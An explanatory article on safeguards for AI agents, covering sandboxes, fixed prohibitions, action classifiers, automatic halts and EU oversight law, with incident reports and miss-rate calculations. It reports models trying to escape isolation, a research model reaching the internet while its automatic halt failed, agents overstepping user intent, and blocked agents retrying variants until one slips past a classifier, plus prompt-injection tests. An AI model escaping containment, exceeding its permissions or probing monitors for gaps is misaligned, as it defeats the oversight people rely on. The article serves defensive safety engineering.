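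Isolation lets an agent act freely inside a closed space. OpenAI trains its most capable models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives the fullest account of the barriers. A sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the computer underneath, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to get out. The July breach showed that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, and OpenAI does not claim its barriers are impossible to breach, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes.

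Most agents also have to leave isolation before they become useful. When OpenAI's employees start using a new model for their own work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. The company then relies more on classifiers, monitoring and the model's own good behaviour. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability.

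Some fixed prohibitions are more reliable than others. A database that refuses every deletion from the agent's account needs no judgement. A rule against a particular command is weaker, because a script can delete the same files without using that command. Anthropic's "hard denies" combine a fixed rule with a model's judgement. Its classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even with the user's consent. A user who wants to do so has to leave the classifier's mode or run the command personally. Administrators can add their own prohibitions. A model still has to recognize that an action would send data outside, so the prohibition can fail if the model misses this.

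A spending limit works without anyone having to decide which payments are wrong. An agent limited to $500 a day can waste no more than that. The limit should cover the whole group, since 20 agents with $500 each can lose $10,000 a day. Limits work best when harm grows with the number of actions. They do little to prevent a leak, because one email can carry an entire customer database.

Claude Code also returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks an agent three times in a row or 20 times in a session. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the run. This keeps an agent from trying variations until one gets past the classifier.

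### A halt that didn't work

On 20 September 2026, a research model that OpenAI was training gained limited internet access through a configuration error. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and a person halted the run by hand only two and a half hours later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and then added two independent barriers.

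Of the nearly three hours, at most 18 minutes passed before a person knew about the alert. The published accounts don't explain why the manual stop took so long, but a person who expects a machine to stop by itself has less reason to hurry. An automatic halt that fails can therefore be worse than none, and a company should test its halts as regularly as its alarms.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The delay comes from servers that briefly store each job's permission to run, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. The stop acts on the machines that run the models, so it works even if a researcher didn't build a stop into their own program.

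If Control Room breaks down, the models' output stops. ETCS similarly stops a train when its permission to move runs out. Both have the disadvantage that a fault in the safety equipment can stop work that was safe.

A large group of agents can take many actions in the 35 seconds it takes to stop a job. In the invented shift, where each agent acts every two minutes, 20 agents would take about six more actions before stopping. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. At the same pace, that many agents would take about 2,900 more actions. The 35 seconds start only after a person or an automatic system has decided to stop the job. OpenAI's monitoring now pauses the work automatically when a research model reaches the internet, without waiting for a person to decide.

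### How an action classifier decides

Anthropic's classifier checks only some of an agent's actions. Reading files and searching text can't change anything, so the agent can do both without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder unchecked, because version control keeps the earlier versions. Most other actions, such as running commands and fetching web pages, go to the classifier unless a narrow rule already allows them.

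The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the contents of whatever the agent has read, so that instructions hidden in a web page can't influence the decision. More than twenty rules describe what to block, such as mass deletions, disabling logs, searching for other people's credentials and skipping safety checks on shared systems. The classifier then checks whether the user authorized the action, and it should treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized.

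The check has two stages. A quick yes-or-no filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flags. Anthropic measured the false-alarm rate on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, and the miss rate on 52 real actions where an agent had gone too far. The last two columns are calculated from these rates.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed | d′ | False blocks in the invented shift |
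|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 2.9 | about 410 |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 3.6 | about 19 |

The second stage improved the classifier's sensitivity and made its response criterion stricter. Anthropic accepted more than twice as many misses to avoid 95% of the false blocks. That is understandable in a product that people can switch off, but a company with more to lose from misses might prefer the quick filter.

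In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) may not want it to overwrite the shared history. Consent is even harder to judge when one agent gives another a task, because the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message and everything the second agent does looks authorized. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier again when an agent hands work over and when the results come back, although the check on the results only adds a warning.

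### Why a classifier is not the same as ATP

ATP and a classifier both stop dangerous actions without waiting for a person. ATP calculates whether the train can still stop, so it stops every train that goes too fast, provided its inputs are right and the brakes work. A classifier estimates whether an action resembles things people have called dangerous, so it can let a dangerous action through even when it has perfect information and a working way to block the action.

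A classifier's misses also don't show in the record, because a dangerous action it approves looks the same there as a safe one. By contrast, when automatic train protection (ATP) stops a train, the driver and the railway both know that something happened.

Moreover, a train doesn't look for a speed that the computer will misjudge. A blocked agent does look for another way to finish its task. Suppose it tries three versions of a dangerous action, and the classifier has an independent 89% chance of blocking each. The chance that at least one gets through is

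1 − 0.89³ = 0.30

Real attempts aren't independent, because a classifier that recognizes one version will often recognize the next. Anthropic also instructs the agent to find a safer approach instead of working around the block. The true figure is probably well below 30%, but an 89% catch rate for single commands doesn't measure protection against an agent that keeps trying.

Changing a classifier can also create new gaps. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. On separate attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. That is a clear improvement, but each new version has to be tested again, unlike the braking formula, which stays the same.

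Another test provides weaker evidence than its result suggests. Trajectory Labs, also hired by Anthropic, tried 72 ways of hijacking an agent through hidden instructions, ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier on. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest models without it, so the classifier had almost nothing to prevent. With only 72 different scenarios, finding no successful attacks is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4% across similar scenarios.

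A safety case is a detailed argument that a system is safe, such as a railway's argument that its trains will stop in time. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats safety cases as a goal and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. For now, a company can measure how often a classifier misses actions in a given set, but it cannot show that the next action will resemble those in the set.

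### How much process safety counts on a person

Chemical plants and refineries have long had to decide how much to rely on someone answering an alarm. Their engineers describe each protection by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the chance that it fails when needed. The risk reduction factor is

RRF = 1 / PFD

A protection that fails one time in ten reduces the risk tenfold. If two protections are independent, their factors multiply.

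Engineers typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the right action one time in ten, according to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, along with regular checks, may reduce that to one in a hundred. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* therefore lets a company count an alarm and the operator's response as reducing risk by a factor of up to ten, provided the alarm gets more documentation, training, testing and maintenance than a general alarm. To claim a larger reduction, the company must treat the whole arrangement, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system, the category that also covers automatic shutdowns. The industry body EEMUA sets the same limit in its definition, *Safety Related Alarm*.

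HSE says such an alarm should be independent of the system that controls the process, have the highest priority, look different from other alarms and stay in view while it is active. It also says that the operator needs training in a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same, and that the company has to state and verify the operator's workload and performance.

A permission prompt meets hardly any of these conditions. It looks the same whether the command is safe or dangerous, and the right response varies. It is usually one of hundreds, and few employers measure how well people answer them. The next table compares Anthropic's results for people and for its classifier on the same scale.

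| Protection | Fails on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| Operator answering a well-designed alarm, typical assumption | 10% | 10 |
| Operator, best case | 1% | 100 |
| Testers answering permission prompts | 86.4% | 1.2 |
| Classifier, same commands | 11.0% | 9.1 |
| Testers and classifier together | 10.4% | 9.6 |
| Earlier classifier, real overeager actions | 17% | 5.9 |

The testers failed nearly nine times as often as HSE typically assumes plant operators will. An alarm alerts plant operators to a problem, and they know in advance how to respond, whereas the testers had to discover the danger themselves. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that operators are more careful. Even with the classifier's help, the testers fell just short of the tenfold risk reduction that engineers usually credit to one operator.

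These factors also suit dangers that arise rarely. HSE uses the probability of failure on demand for protections that have to act no more than once a year. At 2.4 dangerous actions per shift, an agent's interlock would have to act hundreds of times a year, and HSE measures protections used that often by failures per hour. The classifier would let through about 0.26 dangerous actions in an eight-hour shift, or 0.03 an hour. That is about 3,300 times the lowest rate HSE lets a company claim for an ordinary control system with no safety role, which is one failure in 100,000 hours. This doesn't show that the classifier is unacceptable, because the 2.4 is an assumption and a plant's dangerous failures may be far worse than an agent's. But when agents attempt dangerous actions every day, missing even a small share of them can mean frequent harm.

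### Layers that fail together

Risk-reduction factors can be multiplied only if the protections are independent. ISA (2016), a professional society for automation engineers, discusses a team that claimed a hundredfold reduction, tenfold for a plant's control system and tenfold for an alarm on the same system. The alarm had its own sensors, but the control system handled both functions, so one fault could disable both. ISA also asks how much protection the operator can add. HSE advises engineers to look for shared power, wiring, software, premises and maintenance staff, and to use different technologies where they need real independence.

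The checks on an agent are often only partly independent of it. The same company may have trained both the agent and the classifier that checks it, perhaps on similar data. A person who approves an action after reading the agent's description relies on the agent to describe it correctly. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier makes the check more independent, and a person could get a similar benefit by reading the action before the explanation.

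Anthropic's testers and its classifier tended to miss the same commands, but this overlap made little difference because the testers caught so few. It would matter more with a better reviewer. A reviewer who caught 90% of all dangerous commands would lower the joint miss rate from 11% to 1.1% if their misses were independent of the classifier's, but only to 10% if the classifier also missed every command they missed.

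HSE also distinguishes a trip, which reacts when a process leaves its safe limits, from an interlock in the narrow sense, which prevents a dangerous command. A trip should not reset itself without good reason, and the same should apply to an automatic halt on an agent. If the agent resumes after a minute, or a supervisor can restart it with one click, the halt may only cause a delay. HSE adds that a protection should show when it has acted. If a classifier blocks an agent ten times a night, it has prevented ten possible accidents, and it should report them so that someone can investigate the causes.

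### Six questions

These findings suggest a test for deciding whether a person can be the main protection against a particular kind of harm.

1. Is there time? The person has to notice, understand and stop the failure before the harm occurs, including when they start out looking at something else.
2. Is the volume manageable? The person needs to be able to read every item properly and still have some slack, for example by staying busy no more than 70% of the time.
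3. Is failure common enough to hold attention? Searchers missed 30% of targets when one image in 100 contained one, so below that rate an employer should assume a poor catch rate until planted tests show otherwise.
4. Is the harm reversible, by someone who will notice it soon enough?
5. Can the unsafe act be specified, so that a machine can recognize it without judgement?
6. Is there a safe state in which the agent can stop?

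An interlock must replace the person when the harm is irreversible and there is too little time, there are too many actions to review, or failures are too rare to hold the person's attention. The kind of interlock depends on the fifth answer, whether designers can specify the act. If they can, they should prohibit it with a fixed rule or withhold the access it requires. Otherwise they have to use a classifier, and should try to change the other answers by adding a delay or a way to undo the action. If there is no safe state, stopping can itself do harm, so the interlock has to act before the agent begins. If none of this is possible, the agent should not be able to take the action.

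The 1-in-100 threshold is a judgement, and the other questions don't have sharp boundaries either. The test is more useful for finding what is wrong with an arrangement than for scoring it.

| | Deleting production data | Sending a payment | Merging code | Choosing a research direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time? | No, seconds | Only if the system holds it | Yes, until release | Yes, days or weeks |
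| Volume manageable? | Yes, if shown separately | Only for exceptions | Often not | Yes |
| Common enough? | No | No | Usually | Yes |
| Reversible? | Only with a delay or separate backups | Often not | Mostly, until release | Yes, apart from lost time |
| Can be specified? | Yes | Partly | Only the mechanical part | No |
| Safe state? | Yes, data kept | Yes, before sending | Yes, code unmerged | Yes, work paused |
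| Main protection | Fixed prohibition | Limits, then a person | Automatic tests and a person | A person |

Deleting production data is the clearest case for an interlock. Nobody can read and stop a deletion that takes effect within seconds, and blocking it leaves the data unchanged. The database's permissions should block the deletion, so that the block applies however the agent phrases the command. People who sometimes need to delete live data can use an account that the agent can't access, with a delay before the data is permanently deleted.

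For payments, a machine can check the amount and the recipient but not whether the company owes the money. Suppose agents propose 200 payments a day, and 188 of them are under $500 and go to accounts the company has paid before. A fixed rule can let those through up to a daily total and hold the other 12 for a person, who could spend five minutes on each and finish in an hour. The rule should match the account number as well as the supplier's name, because fraudsters often pose as a known supplier and give new bank details. A small false invoice payable to a familiar account would still get through, but the daily total limits the loss.

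Merging code means adding a change to the version everyone shares. Faults are common enough to keep a reviewer interested, and the team can usually reverse a merge. But reviewers fixed only 39% of silent defects in one experiment, and no rule can specify "does what the customer needs". An automatic check should therefore block any merge that fails conditions a machine can test, such as passing tests that the agent didn't write and containing no passwords. The reviewer can then concentrate on what the code is for. Anthropic's classifier is already meant to block code pushed directly to the shared version. The weak point is the number of changes to review, which Anthropic reports is about 25% higher for business customers who use its classifier. Code that could leak data or move money as soon as it goes live should have to pass the stricter tests for those actions.

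Choosing a research direction hardly needs an interlock. An agent may propose a few directions a week, many of them poor, and a bad choice wastes time but can be abandoned. A spending limit on computing would cap the waste. But if the research could be dangerous, for example because it would produce instructions for a weapon, a prohibition should apply before the work starts, because the harm is irreversible once the results exist.

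### Expected harm in the invented shift

The invented shift can show what each protection is worth in money. If nᵢ is the number of dangerous actions of type i, Cᵢ the share that the protection stops and Lᵢ the loss from each one that gets through, the expected harm is

E = Σ nᵢ (1 − Cᵢ) Lᵢ

Suppose agents attempt one severe action, such as deleting the live database, every ten shifts, and each costs $100,000. The other 2.3 dangerous actions in each shift cost $1,000 apiece. A fixed prohibition stops every severe action and none of the others, while the person and the classifier catch both types at the rates in Anthropic's experiment.

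| Protection | A severe action gets through | Expected harm per shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | every 10 shifts | $12,300 |
| Person | every 12 shifts | $10,630 |
| Classifier | every 91 shifts | $1,355 |
| Person and classifier | every 96 shifts | $1,285 |
| Prohibition | never | $2,300 |
| Prohibition and classifier | never | $253 |
| All three | never | $240 |

With these figures, the classifier alone does better than the prohibition alone because it also stops many of the smaller losses. The prohibition does better if a severe action costs more than about $186,000. Using both cuts the harm to less than a fifth of what remains with the classifier alone.

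Adding a person to the classifier saves $70 a shift, but adding a person to both the classifier and the prohibition saves only $13. If 350 actions a shift needed approval and each took 33 seconds to check, the person would spend more than three hours on them. Hardly any employer would pay for that much checking to save so little. If the person instead spent 48 minutes a shift on 24 held actions that are hard to undo, and these included every dangerous action that the classifier and the prohibition let through, catching half of the dangerous ones would save about $127.

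The word "never" in the table is optimistic because a prohibition can have gaps. Railway's delay on deletions, for example, did not cover deletions made by programs. If the rule fails to cover 5% of severe actions, the harm with the prohibition alone rises to $2,800. Adding the classifier reduces it to $308, provided the classifier's misses are unrelated to the gap in the rule. The classifier may also do worse than it did with Anthropic's clearly dangerous commands. If it misses half of the dangerous actions, the harm is $6,150 with the classifier alone and $1,150 with the prohibition added, so an unreliable classifier is a reason to prohibit more actions.

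### Objections to replacing the person

The objection with the best evidence is that rules block legitimate work and people get around them. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about commands. The payroll company Gusto adopted the classifier because prompts were driving its engineers to bypass checks entirely. Railways have had the same problem. The train that crashed at Southall had ATP equipment, but it was switched off.

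People are less likely to bypass an interlock that seldom gets in their way. Prohibitions should therefore cover only a few severe acts and leave the rest to a classifier, whose false blocks usually require only a retry. Users should also be able to make an exception that works once, expires and leaves a record. Anthropic's hard denies don't allow this kind of exception, and a user who leaves the classifier's mode to run one forbidden command and forgets to return loses the protection for everything else. The agent must also be unable to make the exception itself, and Anthropic instructs the classifier to block changes to the agent's own permissions.

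Another objection is that people will lose their skill at spotting danger if machines do it for them. No study has measured this for people supervising agents, but permission prompts seem to give them little practice. A person who catches 13.6% of the dangerous actions in the invented shift recognizes one about every three shifts and never learns about most of the others. The classifier would block about two per shift, and an employer could use those as training material. The objection is stronger when an interlock returns its hardest cases to a person. Claude Code goes back to manual approval after repeated blocks, so a person who has approved nothing all day suddenly has to judge an agent that keeps attempting something dangerous. The prompt should at least explain what the classifier blocked and why, and the agent should stay stopped until the person has read it.

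Finally, it may be unclear who is responsible when no person approved an action, though a person's approval often only seems to settle this. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy, a speaker named Walter complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". Someone who has to approve 600 actions an hour can be blamed for a mistake they had little chance of preventing. A fixed prohibition makes responsibility easier to trace, because somebody wrote it and somebody else decided what it should leave out. Responsibility is harder to trace when a classifier wrongly approves a deletion, because the fault might lie with the company that trained it, the employer that configured it or the user who gave a vague instruction. Before an employer switches off the approval prompts, it should name a person to decide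 what agents may do and to review what the classifier lets through.

### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organization using it to carry out.

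The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output. They must be able to ignore or reverse that output, and to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. Under the article, they should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

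These duties do not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law published in July 2026, postponed their start from 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The stand-alone systems are those in fields such as employment, education, biometrics, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The duties would probably cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that edits a company's website.

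Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and no limit on how many systems one person may oversee. Technical standards might supply such figures, but their delay is one reason the duties were postponed. By October 2026 only the standard on quality management had been published, and the others were still in development. Interlocks can be among the measures a provider builds in, but the article also requires that people can intervene. A company that replaces permission prompts with a classifier in a high-risk system will therefore still need someone who can stop the system, and will have to show that this person can do so effectively.
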